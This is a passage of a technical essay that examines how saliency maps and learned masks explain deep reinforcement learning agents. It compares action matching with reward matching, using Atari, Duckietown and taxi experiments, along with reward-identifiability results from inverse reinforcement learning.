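They then changed the colour of the bricks. The scores of the DQN and QR-DQN agents fell almost to zero, while the actor-critics' scores hardly changed. Recolouring the score display and the surrounding wall, which altered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any agent's score. Before the change, the QR-DQN agents had scored about as well as the actor-critics, so nobody could have predicted the drop from their scores. Three other saliency methods showed the same difference between the agents in how much they relied on the bricks.

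Beylier and colleagues also built a version of Pong with two balls and ran trials in which an agent could reach only one. The agents mostly went for the ball that had received more saliency, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours.

These results show that saliency, added up over objects and many frames, can predict which agents will fail when an object changes. They don't support interpretations of single frames. Recolouring the bricks tests only whether their appearance matters to the agent, while the tunnel claim was about what the agent does with them.

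### Randomising the weights

Huber and colleagues wanted tests that did not depend on a human reader. They trained DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout and compared five methods that work by altering the input. Two were the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues and SARFA. The others came from image classification:

- Occlusion sensitivity slides a single-coloured square over the frame and records the value of the chosen action.
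- RISE runs the network on many randomly masked frames and averages the masks, weighted by the value that each one produced.
- LIME divides the frame into patches of similar pixels and fits a simple model that predicts the value from which patches are visible.

In their first test, which Adebayo and colleagues had proposed for image classifiers, the researchers replace the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. After each layer, they draw a new map and compare it with the original. A map that describes what the network has learned should change a great deal. Randomising the output layer alone makes the action values meaningless, so a map that changes little after this step probably doesn't describe what the network has learned.

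Most of the methods passed when tested on 1,000 states per game. LIME maps stayed similar on one of three similarity measures, but that measure compares edges, and the outlines of LIME's patches don't depend on the weights. The blur method had a more serious problem because its maps depended little on the output layer.

Huber and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time to find the cause. Painting the spots black instead of blurring them made hardly any difference. Scoring each spot only by its effect on the chosen action, instead of on all the actions, made the maps depend far more on the output layer, so the fault was in the scoring formula.

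A short calculation suggests why. The last layer of a DQN multiplies the activity of the layer before it by a weight matrix $W$, with one row per action. If a blur changes that activity by $d$, the action values change by $Wd$, and the blur score is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert Wd \rVert^2$. Suppose the $n$ rows of $W$ contain independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The average score is then

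$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert Wd \rVert^2\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, n \sigma^2 \lVert d \rVert^2 .$$

On average, the map shows how strongly each blur changes the layer before the output, regardless of what the output layer had learned. The effect on a single action's value is $w_a \cdot d$, where $w_a$ is that action's row of output weights and $d$ is the change in the layer before the output. This effect averages to zero, and the weights determine which spots raise the value and which lower it. Huber and colleagues similarly explain their result by noting that the original formula responds to any general disturbance in the outputs. Puri and colleagues had already criticised the formula for this.

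This weakens some of the evidence from the blur maps. Greydanus and colleagues applied the same formula to the logits of their Pong and Space Invaders agents, so their maps may partly show what the earlier layers detect, whether or not the network uses it to choose a move. The experiment with hint pixels is less affected, because networks trained on the hints had to detect them in the earlier layers too.

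A method can also pass the randomisation test and still be bad, since a map that changed arbitrarily with the weights would do very well. Huber and colleagues use the test only to rule out methods that do not work.

### Uncovering the frame in order of importance

Input degradation tests whether the pixels that a map ranks highest affect the output most. The usual version hides the highest-ranked pixels first and records how quickly the output falls. Huber and colleagues thought this was too similar to how the maps are made, so they hid the whole frame and then uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, starting with the highest-ranked. If the map ranks the pixels correctly, the output rises early and the area under its curve is large.

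This requires choosing which output to measure. As the example of the extra row of bricks showed, a DQN's action values contain both an estimate of how well the game is going and a ranking of the moves, and hiding part of the input can change one without changing the other.

Huber and colleagues therefore measured two quantities. For the state value they used the value of the chosen action, divided by its value on the full frame. For the choice of action they used the advantage, which is how far that action's value exceeds the average over all actions:

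$$A(s,a) = q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} q(s,b).$$

Raising or lowering every value by the same amount leaves the advantage unchanged. With black as the filler for hidden pixels, the average areas for two of the methods and for randomly generated maps were as follows:

| Game | State value: occlusion | State value: SARFA | State value: random map | Choice: occlusion | Choice: SARFA | Choice: random map |
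|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 1.22 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Breakout | 3.16 | 1.97 | 2.13 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

In every game, occlusion explained the state value better than SARFA did, and SARFA explained the choice of action better. In Breakout, each did worse than a random map on the other's task, and versions of LIME beat both methods. Which method is most faithful to a DQN therefore depends on whether the map is meant to explain the choice of action or the state value, although both come from the same output.

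In Ms. Pac-Man, none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at marked the displayed score, whereas maps from all the other methods often did. They point out that the score is highly informative about a state's value, but that the rules give a player no reason to consult it before moving. A network may still use it, however. In Amidar, players don't need the score either, yet false scores shortened the agent's games.

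The results also depended on how the test hid the pixels. When Huber and colleagues filled the hidden area with random noise instead of black, the random maps beat all the methods at explaining the choice of action in Frostbite and Space Invaders. On the noise test, occlusion with a grey square did much better than with a black one, scoring 2.98 instead of 0.54 on the state value in Ms. Pac-Man. On the test with black filler, the grey version scored only 0.32, below the random maps. Blurring, which is meant to avoid choosing a colour, had the same weakness.

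This happened even though the researchers had tried 4,918 combinations of settings and picked ones that did well on both fillers together. They conclude that each method shows how the network reacts to one kind of change, not which region mattered most in general. Black squares suit Ms. Pac-Man because the game's background is black, so covering a ghost with black deletes it.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) makes the same point about supervised learning in general, where the ranking of attribution methods on such tests depends heavily on what replaces the removed features. The problem is therefore not limited to Atari or DQNs, and a single faithfulness score means little unless it is reported with the replacement used.

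Comparing the maps with an independent answer would settle such disagreements, but a trained agent rarely has one. The hint pixels of Greydanus and colleagues were an exception, because the researchers had put the answer into the frame themselves. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) have begun to build another such answer in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*. They rewrote the Atari console as a program that exactly reproduces the memory and screen of a reference emulator on 64 games and also provides derivatives.

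In Space Invaders, the ordinary derivative of the screen with respect to the joystick was zero everywhere, even though the joystick moves the cannon. The cannon's position is a whole number, so an infinitesimal push doesn't change it. When Maier and colleagues smoothed the position slightly, the derivative fell entirely on the cannon. A gradient map can therefore be completely wrong even when the mechanism is fully known. The smoothed derivatives also offer a partial way around a problem Yang and colleagues described, which is that no derivative leads from the command through the game to the reward. But they are approximations by design, and Maier and colleagues have so far applied them only to the console, which is not a learned agent.

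### Information in the shape of a mask

Learned masks can give the agent information about the pixels they hide, a problem that blurring and occlusion do not have. A blurred spot moves across the frame on a fixed grid, regardless of what is in the picture. SSINet, the mask network of Shi and colleagues, processes the whole frame before producing a mask. The mask's shape can therefore depend on the pixels it removes, and the agent receives that shape in its input.

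In an extreme case in Breakout, the ball is falling on the left. The mask network detects it, but outputs a mask that hides the ball and keeps only the left end of the brick wall. If the agent happens to respond to half a wall by moving left, the action matches and the training loss is low. Someone looking at the mask would conclude that the bricks on the left explain the move, but those bricks would have looked the same with the ball on the right. The agent learned the ball's position from the outline of the mask, an effect known as leakage.

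SSINet limits the risk by freezing the agent, so the agent cannot learn to read a code in the masks and the mask network can only exploit reactions the agent already has. The masks also follow lane lines and tennis players closely, which a crude code would not do. But neural networks can react strongly to pictures unlike any in their training, and the mask network's training favors any mask that produces the right action. The mask network also starts from the agent's own convolutional layers, which already represent the ball. The penalty on large masks doesn't help much, since it penalizes a small patch of wall no more than a ball. The mask weights can take any value between 0 and 1, so information could be hidden in the brightness of a lane line as well as in its outline.

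High agreement between masked and unmasked actions cannot rule out leakage, because a leaking mask would also produce high agreement. The stricter condition, that the action stay the same however the hidden pixels change, would expose the leak. For example, if the experimenter keeps the mask fixed and moves the hidden ball to the right, the agent still chooses "left" on the masked frame but now chooses "right" on the full frame. VisionMask's masks may also leak, since they too come from a network that sees the full frame.

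Shi and colleagues also trained new agents that could see only the pixels kept by a given kind of mask. With SSINet masks, the agents averaged 2,755 points in Enduro, against 1,741 with blur maps and 820 with gradient maps. The ranking was the same in Seaquest and Space Invaders. The masks preserve enough information to play well. But these agents were not frozen, so they could learn to read the masks' outlines, which leaves even more room for leakage. The scores therefore do not show how much of the information was in the kept pixels.

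### Masked agents that earn more

Shi and colleagues also tested their original driving agent with masked frames as input. They had trained it on one Duckietown map and tested it on ten, averaging the return over 15 episodes on each. The agent's average return was higher with masked frames than with full ones on nine of the ten maps, including the training map. The exception was a city map with S-shaped bends. They take the higher returns as confirmation that the masks keep what is relevant to the task and filter out the rest.

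The result casts doubt on whether the mask describes the original agent. Two policies that always take the same actions earn the same return on average, so if the masked agent earned more, it must have steered differently often enough to affect its return. With only 15 episodes per map, some of the gaps may be due to chance, but it is hard to explain by chance why nine out of ten are in the same direction.

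The most natural explanation is that the scenery had been disturbing the original agent and the mask removed the disturbance. If so, the scenery affected what the original agent did, and an accurate map of that agent would have to mark it, but the mask leaves it dark. The mask describes a better driver, made up of the mask network and the agent together. It may also be a fair guide to what lane-following requires, which is a fact about the task.

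A further experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers kept the agent fixed and trained several mask networks with different penalties on mask size. They scored each mask by multiplying the share of hand-marked features it kept (the right edge line and the dashed centre line) by the share of the background it removed. This score correlated with the return on four maps, with $R^2$ between 0.50 and 0.76, so returns rose as the masks came closer to what a human driver would look at. All the masks were supposed to explain the same network, so their returns can't show which explanation is true of it.

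Researchers nonetheless commonly judge explanations by the agent's performance. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they remove the features that an explanation marks as critical and take a larger drop in performance as a sign of higher fidelity. They may also remove the uncritical features and expect little change. A mask that improves the agent's driving fails this second test, although Shi and colleagues count the improvement as a success.

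Which method scores best can depend on the test. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) compares ways of ranking the inputs of robot policies that turn images and instructions into movements. Its test removes the top-ranked blocks of input, runs the robot again from the same starting point and measures how far its success rate falls. Rankings based on complete runs did better than rankings based on how much the next action changed, both on this test and on one that kept only the top blocks. Scores for keeping only the top blocks were low for every method, 0.104 at best. An input that greatly changes the next movement may not affect whether the robot finishes the task, so a ranking by immediate effect can describe the network correctly and still do badly on a test of success.

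## When equal outputs and equal rewards come apart

A mask can preserve the network's next move without picking out what the agent needs in order to score. Yang and colleagues take this as a reason to stop judging masks by the move. Their alternative, **reward matching**, judges input features by whether the reward stays the same when only those features reach the network. If $R(s, a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, the condition is

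$$R(s, \pi(m \odot s)) \approx R(s, \pi(s)).$$

The game itself stays in state $s$. Only the network receives the masked frame, and the emulator then rewards whatever action comes back.

Yang and colleagues support the change with a general argument and two examples, one in which different actions earn the same reward and one in which the same action earns different rewards.

### From training on reward to explaining by reward

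The general argument has four steps:

1. In deep reinforcement learning the agent's action is the network's output, so matching actions means matching outputs.
2. A method that matches outputs explains the network's forward pass, the computation that turns a frame into an action.
3. That is enough for a classifier, because its training objective is to make its outputs agree with the true labels. A reinforcement learning agent has no labels for its actions, and its training objective is reward.
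4. Actions therefore reflect the agent's reward-driven behaviour only indirectly, so an explanation of the agent must preserve the reward.

Treating actions as outputs is nearly right. A driving network outputs a steering angle, which is its action. A DQN's action is only the position of its largest output, so matching the action leaves most of the output unconstrained. The argument still holds, because action matching compares only actions in both cases.

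"Forward pass" is a slightly too strong description of what action matching explains. The condition $\pi(m \odot s) \approx \pi(s)$ depends only on which outputs go with which inputs, although Yang and colleagues write that action matching relates only to the network's architecture and parameters. If two networks with different layers and weights compute the same function, exactly the same masks satisfy the condition for both. Action matching therefore explains that function, but not the steps by which the network computes it.

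The contrast with classifiers is weaker than it looks, because a classifier also has an output and a training objective that one can explain separately. Beechey and colleagues point out that researchers in supervised learning use Shapley values to explain both a model's predictions and its loss (the error that training reduces). Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a husky "wolf" because of the snow behind it. The snow explains the prediction, but to say that it also raised the loss, one needs the correct label, which is not in the network. Researchers still count an account of the predictions as an explanation of the classifier. Rewards are harder to explain than losses, because a loss follows from the output and the label by a known formula, whereas a reward depends on an emulator and may arrive many steps later. Even so, an agent's outputs are also worth explaining.

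The last step needs a further premise, because the fact that training optimised reward concerns how the weights came about, while the conclusion concerns what an explanation of the finished agent has to preserve. One possible premise is that the finished network itself aims at the reward. Yang and colleagues call maximum reward the "intrinsic goal" of such agents, but this is an empirical claim about each network, and the training objective alone does not settle it. Another possible premise is that people who ask for explanations care about performance, which is often true of engineers but is a claim about the person asking.

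The step takes a lot for granted, as the case of a network trained without reward shows. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained networks to drive a simulated taxi purely by copying the choices of an optimal policy. Suppose one of these copies had the same weights as a network trained on reward. By the argument above, action matching would explain the copy, because it had labels for its actions. The network trained on reward would need reward matching, even though the two would respond identically to every input.

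Exact action matching already preserves the reward. If $\pi(m \odot s) = \pi(s)$, the emulator receives the same command in the same state, so the expected reward is the same. The requirement that an explanation preserve the reward is therefore not a reason to reject action matching.

Yang and colleagues need the stronger claim that an explanation should preserve *only* the reward, so that a feature that changes the action but not the reward is unnecessary. Their steering example is meant to support this claim. If the claim is right, reward matching has an advantage, because its smallest mask can never be larger than the smallest mask that preserves the action exactly.

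### Different steering, equal reward

In a driving task that rewards avoiding collisions, a car approaches an oncoming blue car. It can move left by 0.12 or 0.15, and both moves avoid the blue car and earn the same reward. Yang and colleagues regard both as the same behaviour, avoidance. A mask that has to reproduce the exact number may keep parts of the scene that only change the move by a few hundredths. They compare this to overfitting.

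An invented network makes the disagreement concrete. Let $c$ be 1 when the blue car is visible and $\ell$ be 1 when the centre line is visible, and let the network move left by

$$a = 0.12\,c + 0.03\,\ell.$$

Any movement of at least 0.10 clears the blue car and earns a reward of 1.

| What the network receives | Movement to the left | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Blue car and centre line | 0.15 | 1 |
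| Blue car only | 0.12 | 1 |
| Centre line only | 0.03 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The smallest mask that preserves the action keeps both the blue car and the centre line, while the smallest mask that preserves the reward keeps only the blue car. Both results are correct, because the centre line contributes 0.03 to the movement but nothing to avoiding this collision. Anyone who wants to predict the car's path needs to know about the line, so calling it redundant without qualification assumes that only the reward matters.

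The comparison with overfitting is misleading for the same reason. An overfitted model makes errors on new data, but the claim that the centre line adds 0.03 would remain true of this network on any road. The reward-preserving mask, however, would have to include the line if the blue car were wider and clearing it took a movement of 0.14, even though the network had not changed.

The example shows a weakness of action matching, which measures the difference between two actions without regard to their consequences. Under the loss that Shi and colleagues used for SSINet, hiding the line adds $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.03)^2 = 0.00045$ to the loss, whether the road is empty or a lorry is approaching. Whether the line stays in the mask then depends on the penalty for large masks. Ignoring any difference below 0.05 would remove the line here, but it would also remove it on the road where clearing the car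 takes 0.14. The reward distinguishes the differences that matter for the task from those that don't. This seems to be the best reason for reward matching, and it doesn't depend on claiming that action matching fails to explain the agent.

Exact ties in reward are also rarer than the example suggests. In Duckietown, which Yang and colleagues also use, the reward combines terms for speed and for keeping to the right side of the lane with a penalty for obstacles. Two steering angles will usually earn slightly different rewards, so reward matching needs a tolerance too. Even if a steering difference of 0.03 doesn't change the current reward, it can put the car in another part of the lane if it persists for fifty steps.

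Atari games have discrete actions, with nothing between "left" and "stay", so a mask cannot reproduce an action too precisely. The closest parallel is requiring a mask to preserve the action probabilities. Yang and colleagues always use a deterministic action when they test their agents, so a mask that only raises the probability of the most probable action has no effect on play. Commands with the same effect provide another parallel. In Breakout, the fire button launches the ball and does nothing while the ball is in play. If a mask makes the network output "fire" instead of "stay" in mid-rally, it fails the action test, but the game continues unchanged.

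Most ties in Atari occur because the reward is usually zero. Yang and colleagues found a nonzero reward on 1.36% of steps in Pong, 4.37% in Breakout and 3.59% in Space Invaders. In the driving example, equal rewards meant that both moves had avoided the car. In Breakout they usually mean only that no brick has broken yet, so moving the paddle towards the ball and moving it away can earn the same reward despite being different behaviours. The driving example therefore applies to Atari only if the reward is summed over enough steps to include the consequences of each move.

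In their closing discussion, Yang and colleagues accept that the features found by action matching help users predict what the agent will do, and they hope the two principles can complement each other. This position is easier to defend than the claim that action matching cannot truly interpret the agent.

### The same move, a different reward

In the other example, one ball is falling on the left and another in the middle. The agent moves right, which earns a positive reward in a catching game and a negative one in an avoiding game. Yang and colleagues suggest that the catching agent moved to reach the middle ball and the avoiding agent moved to escape the left one. They argue that action matching would pick out the same features for both agents because the action is the same.

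Whether that is so depends on what differs between the two games, and the example leaves room for several answers.

Suppose the same frozen network plays both games. Because the network doesn't change, a correct account of it must be the same in both. The same is true of the Breakout agent whose emulator someone has rewritten to subtract points for bricks.

Reward matching would not tell the games apart either. Suppose touching a ball is worth 1 in the catching game and −1 in the avoiding game, and everything else is worth 0 in both. Then $R_{\text{avoid}} = -R_{\text{catch}}$, and for any two actions $a$ and $a'$

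$$\left(R_{\text{avoid}}(s,a) - R_{\text{avoid}}(s,a')\right)^2 = \left(R_{\text{catch}}(s,a) - R_{\text{catch}}(s,a')\right)^2.$$

Reward matching compares two rewards, so reversing the sign of both doesn't change whether they match. A mask that preserves the reward in one game therefore preserves it in the other. If identical explanations are a fault here, reward matching has it too.

Suppose instead that each game has its own network, trained for that game, and that the two happen to agree in this state. This fits best with what Yang and colleagues write about the agents' intentions. But action matching may still give the two networks different explanations, because it tests each one on masked frames, where they may disagree.

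Two very simple policies are enough to show this. Let $x_1$ be 1 if there is a ball in the middle and $x_2$ be 1 if there is a ball on the left, with 0 for no ball. The catching policy $\pi_1$ moves right when $x_1$ is positive and otherwise stays. The avoiding policy $\pi_2$ moves right when $x_2$ is positive and otherwise stays. With both balls on the screen, $x = (1, 1)$ and both policies move right. Hiding a feature sets it to 0:

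| Features kept | Input to the policy | $\pi_1$ (catching) | $\pi_2$ (avoiding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | (1, 1) | right | right |
| $x_1$ only | (1, 0) | right | stay |
| $x_2$ only | (0, 1) | stay | right |
| None | (0, 0) | stay | stay |

The smallest mask that preserves the action keeps only $x_1$ for the catching policy and only $x_2$ for the avoiding policy. Action matching therefore attributes one policy's move to the middle ball and the other's to the left ball, the difference that Yang and colleagues expected it to miss. It would miss this difference only if the two networks also agreed on the masked frames.

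Beechey and colleagues describe a similar pair of imaginary driving agents that both turn right with certainty. The first relies only on the direction on a road sign, and the second turns right if it can read either the direction or the distance. The Shapley values for turning right are 0.5 for direction and 0 for distance in the first agent, and 0.25 for each in the second.

Trained networks can agree in this way over a whole task. Gross and colleagues trained 100 taxi networks on the same expert choices, starting each from different random weights. The taxi must complete five jobs, carrying passengers to their destinations, before it runs out of fuel. Passengers appear at random, so a few test runs could not prove that two networks behave alike. Gross and colleagues instead computed all the states each network could reach and the probability of each transition. The results were identical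 for 82 of the 100 networks, and all 82 finished the five jobs with probability 1.

They then ranked the ten input features of each network by gradient saliency. They list 21 of the 82 networks. Each of the 21 shares its ranking with at least one other network, yet there are still nine different rankings among them. The differences are modest, since the same feature ranks first in all 21, and fuel and the taxi's two coordinates always take the next three places, in varying order.

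Five of the networks that had been indistinguishable over five jobs then had to complete more jobs. At seven jobs, their probabilities of success were 0, 1, 0, 0.176 and 0.94. The networks had always computed different functions, but the original task never included the inputs on which they differed.

The rankings are weaker evidence than the diverging success rates. Gross and colleagues averaged the saliency over every state in the expert data, including states that the taxi never reaches in the five-job task. The networks may choose different actions in those states, so some of the differences in ranking may reflect different choices rather than different reasons for the same choice. The experiment also did not test whether a network's ranking predicts how the network fails.

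One network in one game can also earn different rewards for the same output if the reward depends on chance or on something hidden. Suppose the falling object is a parcel that contains a coin or a bomb with equal probability, and the screen shows only the parcel. The agent catches it and earns 1 one time and −1 another. The network received the same input both times, so its move has the same explanation, and nothing on the screen can explain why the rewards differed. An explanation of the move that changed with the parcel's contents would wrongly attribute a difference in luck to the agent.

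In reward matching, the two rewards can differ even when the mask hides nothing, if the game draws the contents afresh for the masked run. In the parcel game, the squared difference is then 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so it averages 2 even for a perfect mask. To avoid this, the experimenter has to compare expected rewards or replay the game with the same random draws.

If the agent has a memory, information hidden from the current frame may still be in the network's input. For example, an earlier frame may have shown the bomb going into the parcel. The current frame is then the same in both cases, but the network's full input differs, so the reasons for the same move may differ too.

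### Many policies for one return

The two examples are instances of a general fact, which is that a reward need not determine a single policy, nor a policy a single reward. Many policies can earn the same return. For example, a taxi that has to go four blocks east and four blocks north on an empty grid has $\binom{8}{4} = 70$ shortest routes, and all of them have the same return if every block carries the same penalty. A policy that chooses among these routes at random, in any proportions, also earns that return.

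Knowing that a route is one of the shortest explains why the taxi didn't drive west, but not why it went north first. An explanation that preserves only the return, however accurate, doesn't explain the choice between actions with equal returns. The road sign at the junction is an example, and Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) used an earlier version of it to make the same point in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*.

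Policies can also differ in states they never reach. The taxi networks could differ in this way, and the differences appeared only when the task became longer.

### Many rewards for one policy

The same policy can also be optimal for many reward functions. This is a central problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell call it degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere (The Gradient, *Learning from humans*). Every policy then earns the same reward, so whatever an agent does is optimal.

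Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives Ng and Russell's condition for a reward that depends only on the current state. An optimal policy picks the action with the highest sum of current reward and discounted future value. The current reward is the same for every action, so it drops out, and what remains is

$$\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, v_\pi(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, v_\pi(s') \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

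This condition requires the policy's action to lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to. Because the values under a fixed policy are weighted sums of the rewards, if two reward functions meet the condition, so does their sum, and so does either one multiplied by any positive number. Ng and Russell narrow the choice by preferring a reward that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives. The researcher adds this heuristic, and the observed behaviour gives no evidence for it over other heuristics.

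Some of the alternatives look nothing like the original reward. *Potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, starts from any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, its potential, with zero for states where the game has ended. The new reward is

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In the return, almost all the added terms cancel. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it leads to, and the next step subtracts the same amount. Over $n$ steps from $s_0$, the total addition is

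$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\, \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^n\, \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

As $n$ grows, the first term on the right shrinks to zero, so every return from $s_0$ changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does. All the action values in a state shift by the same amount, so the optimal actions stay the same.

In Breakout, let the potential be minus the distance, in steps of the paddle, between the paddle and the spot where the ball will land. Suppose the paddle is five steps too far to the right, and $\gamma = 0.99$:

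| Move | New distance | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 0 | $0.99 \times (-4) + 5 = 1.04$ |
| Stay | 5 | 0 | $0.99 \times (-5) + 5 = 0.05$ |
| Right | 6 | 0 | $0.99 \times (-6) + 5 = -0.94$ |

Exactly the same policies are optimal under the original reward and the shaped one, even though the original gives points only for breaking bricks and the shaped one seems to give points for following the ball.

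This creates a problem for matching the reward of a single step. Under the original reward, all three moves earn zero here, so a mask that hides the entire frame passes. Under the shaped reward, if the frozen network moves left, the mask has to keep enough of the frame for the network to still output "left". The explanation changes from an empty frame to the ball and paddle, although the network and the set of optimal policies are the same. Matching the return over the whole game avoids the problem, because the masked and unmasked runs start from the same state and shaping changes both returns by $-\Phi(s_0)$.

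Even watching the agent learn may not reveal which reward it received. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with the potentials added to its initial action values. Both make the same updates throughout learning, and their behaviour is indistinguishable under a broad class of rules for choosing actions.

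Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much of a reward function remains undetermined when an observer has unlimited data. This depends on how the agent chooses its actions. If it takes only optimal actions, and takes each of them at least some of the time, the observer can learn which actions are best in each state but not how much better they are. The observer therefore can't detect any change to the reward that leaves the best actions the same.

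An agent's behaviour reveals more about its reward when it sometimes makes mistakes, and makes worse ones less often. Skalse and colleagues consider a policy that picks each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta A_\star(s,a))$, where $A_\star$ is the action's advantage under optimal play and $\beta$ controls how strongly the agent favours better actions. If $\beta = 1$ and the agent moves left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.3, the advantages differ by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The reward can still change in two ways without changing the policy. One is potential-based shaping. The other is to move reward between the possible results of an action while keeping its average the same, so a move that gives a reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability is indistinguishable from one that always gives 1.

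These results assume that the observer knows how the agent's choices depend on the reward, but nobody knows this for a trained network. Weitkamp and colleagues' Seaquest agent never learned to surface for air, and an observer who assumed it played optimally would conclude that running out of air carries no penalty. Skalse and colleagues list this kind of false assumption among the limits of their analysis.

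Someone who trained the agent can look up the reward function in the code. "It moved right because catching the ball is rewarded" may then be a correct account of why training favoured the move. But the evidence for that account comes from the code and the training process, since the same moves would fit many other rewards. Yang and colleagues overlook this ambiguity when they state that rewards "directly represent the agent's behaviours".

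The ambiguity is often harmless while the environment stays the same, because any reward function with the same optimal policies will do for choosing actions, but it can matter a great deal when the environment changes. Suppose that during training, moving left from a certain position always brings the paddle under the ball. The reward function also assigns a number to the same move falling short, but this never happens, so the number could be 100 or −100 without affecting behaviour. If the joystick then becomes sluggish and the move sometimes does fall short, the reward functions with these two numbers have opposite optimal policies.

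Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when an action's possible results change, a reward function that fitted the old environment perfectly can assign that action any expected reward in the new one. They suggest collecting behaviour from several environments to reduce the ambiguity, since rewards that agree in one may differ in another.

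## Masks trained to keep the reward the same

Yang and colleagues use reinforcement learning a second time to find masks that pass the reward-matching test. They keep the trained agent frozen and train a new network to draw masks. They call the method RL-in-RL, short for "RL interpreting RL".

### How a mask network learns from rewards

As in SSINet, the mask network reuses the agent's feature-extracting layers as an encoder. Training changes only the decoder, which turns the encoder's output into a mask $m_\theta(s)$.

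For a state $s$, the frozen agent chooses one action from the full frame, $a = \pi(s)$, and another from the masked frame, $\tilde a = \pi(m_\theta(s) \odot s)$. The simulator returns the reward for taking each action in $s$, and the mask network is trained to reduce the difference between the two rewards.

Matching the two actions would be easier than keeping the reward the same. Every step from the mask to the action is differentiable, so Shi and colleagues could train SSINet by supervised learning, but the emulator provides no derivative from the action to the reward.

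Reinforcement learning does not need that derivative, since it tries actions and makes the better ones more probable. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the mask network and the frozen agent as a single new policy, and give it a new reward:

$$\tilde r = -D\big(R(s, a),\; R(s, \tilde a)\big).$$

$D$ is a distance, so the new policy earns the highest possible reward, zero, when the two original rewards are equal. The paper defines $D$ as the squared error in one place and as the Euclidean distance in another, which for single numbers is the absolute difference. The squared error penalizes small mismatches less, so a gap of 0.05 lowers the reward by 0.0025 instead of 0.05.

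The training algorithm is PPO, one of the actor-critics. Leaving out PPO's limits on the size of each update, the mask weights change in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi\big(\tilde a \mid m_\theta(s) \odot s\big)\,\hat A,$$

where $\hat A$ is how much better the action did than expected. The derivative runs from the action's probability back through the frozen agent to the mask, and the emulator contributes only the number $\hat A$.

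Suppose a driving agent earns 0.80 on the full frame. Under the current mask, PPO samples one steering angle that earns 0.30 and another that earns 0.75. With the squared error, the new rewards are −0.25 and −0.0025. The update changes the mask to make the frozen agent more likely to choose the second angle.

Each episode of this new task lasts one step, after which the simulator resets. If the masked agent kept driving, a slightly different steering angle would soon give it a different view of the road, and the comparison would no longer be for the same state.

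To rule out masks that keep the whole frame, the full objective also contains SSINet's penalty on mask size:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[\tilde r] - \alpha \lVert m_\theta(s) \rVert_1 .$$

In AirRaid, an Atari shooting game, masks trained with $\alpha = 0$ highlighted almost everything. As Yang and colleagues raised $\alpha$ to 0.4, the background and buildings faded, while the player and enemy aircraft stayed bright.

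Matching rewards over several steps requires a longer comparison. The $K$-step version replaces each reward with a discounted sum of $K$ rewards:

$$\tilde r^K = -D\big(G_K(s, a),\; G_K(s, \tilde a)\big), \qquad G_K(s, a) = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{K-1} r_K.$$

Here $r_1, \dots, r_K$ are the rewards that follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then chooses its own actions from full frames. The two runs differ only in whether the agent chooses its first action from the full frame or the masked frame. The mask therefore shows which pixels the agent needed at one moment to collect the next $K$ rewards.

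Training the mask network requires the agent's weights, access to the reward and a simulator that can run two actions from the same state. Recorded games contain the reward for only one of the two actions, so they are not enough. Similarly, a car on a real road cannot return to the same moment to try another steering angle. Once trained, the network needs only a frame to produce a mask, but checking that the mask preserves the reward still requires the simulator.

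### Returns under the mask

Yang and colleagues compared four kinds of mask by the average return of a policy that sees only the masked frames. Each figure is an average over five random seeds:

| Game | RL-in-RL | SSINet (learned action matching) | Blur maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,802 | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,561 | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 738 | 740 | 563 | 298 |

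RL-in-RL leads SSINet by less than 2% in Enduro and about 9% in Seaquest, and SSINet is very slightly ahead in Space Invaders. The table doesn't include the spread between seeds, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues call the two methods comparable. The gap is much larger between masks from a trained network and maps computed one patch or one derivative at a time.

This is expected if both trained methods work. A mask that preserves every action also preserves the return, so the return cannot be used to judge which principle explains the agent better.

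The Enduro figures for the three older methods also match, to the nearest point, those that Shi and colleagues published three years earlier. Shi and colleagues got their figures by training new agents on masked frames. If Yang and colleagues used the same procedure, their agents could also have learned to read information from the outlines of the masks. The table would then show how useful the masks are to a new agent rather than what the original agent relied on.

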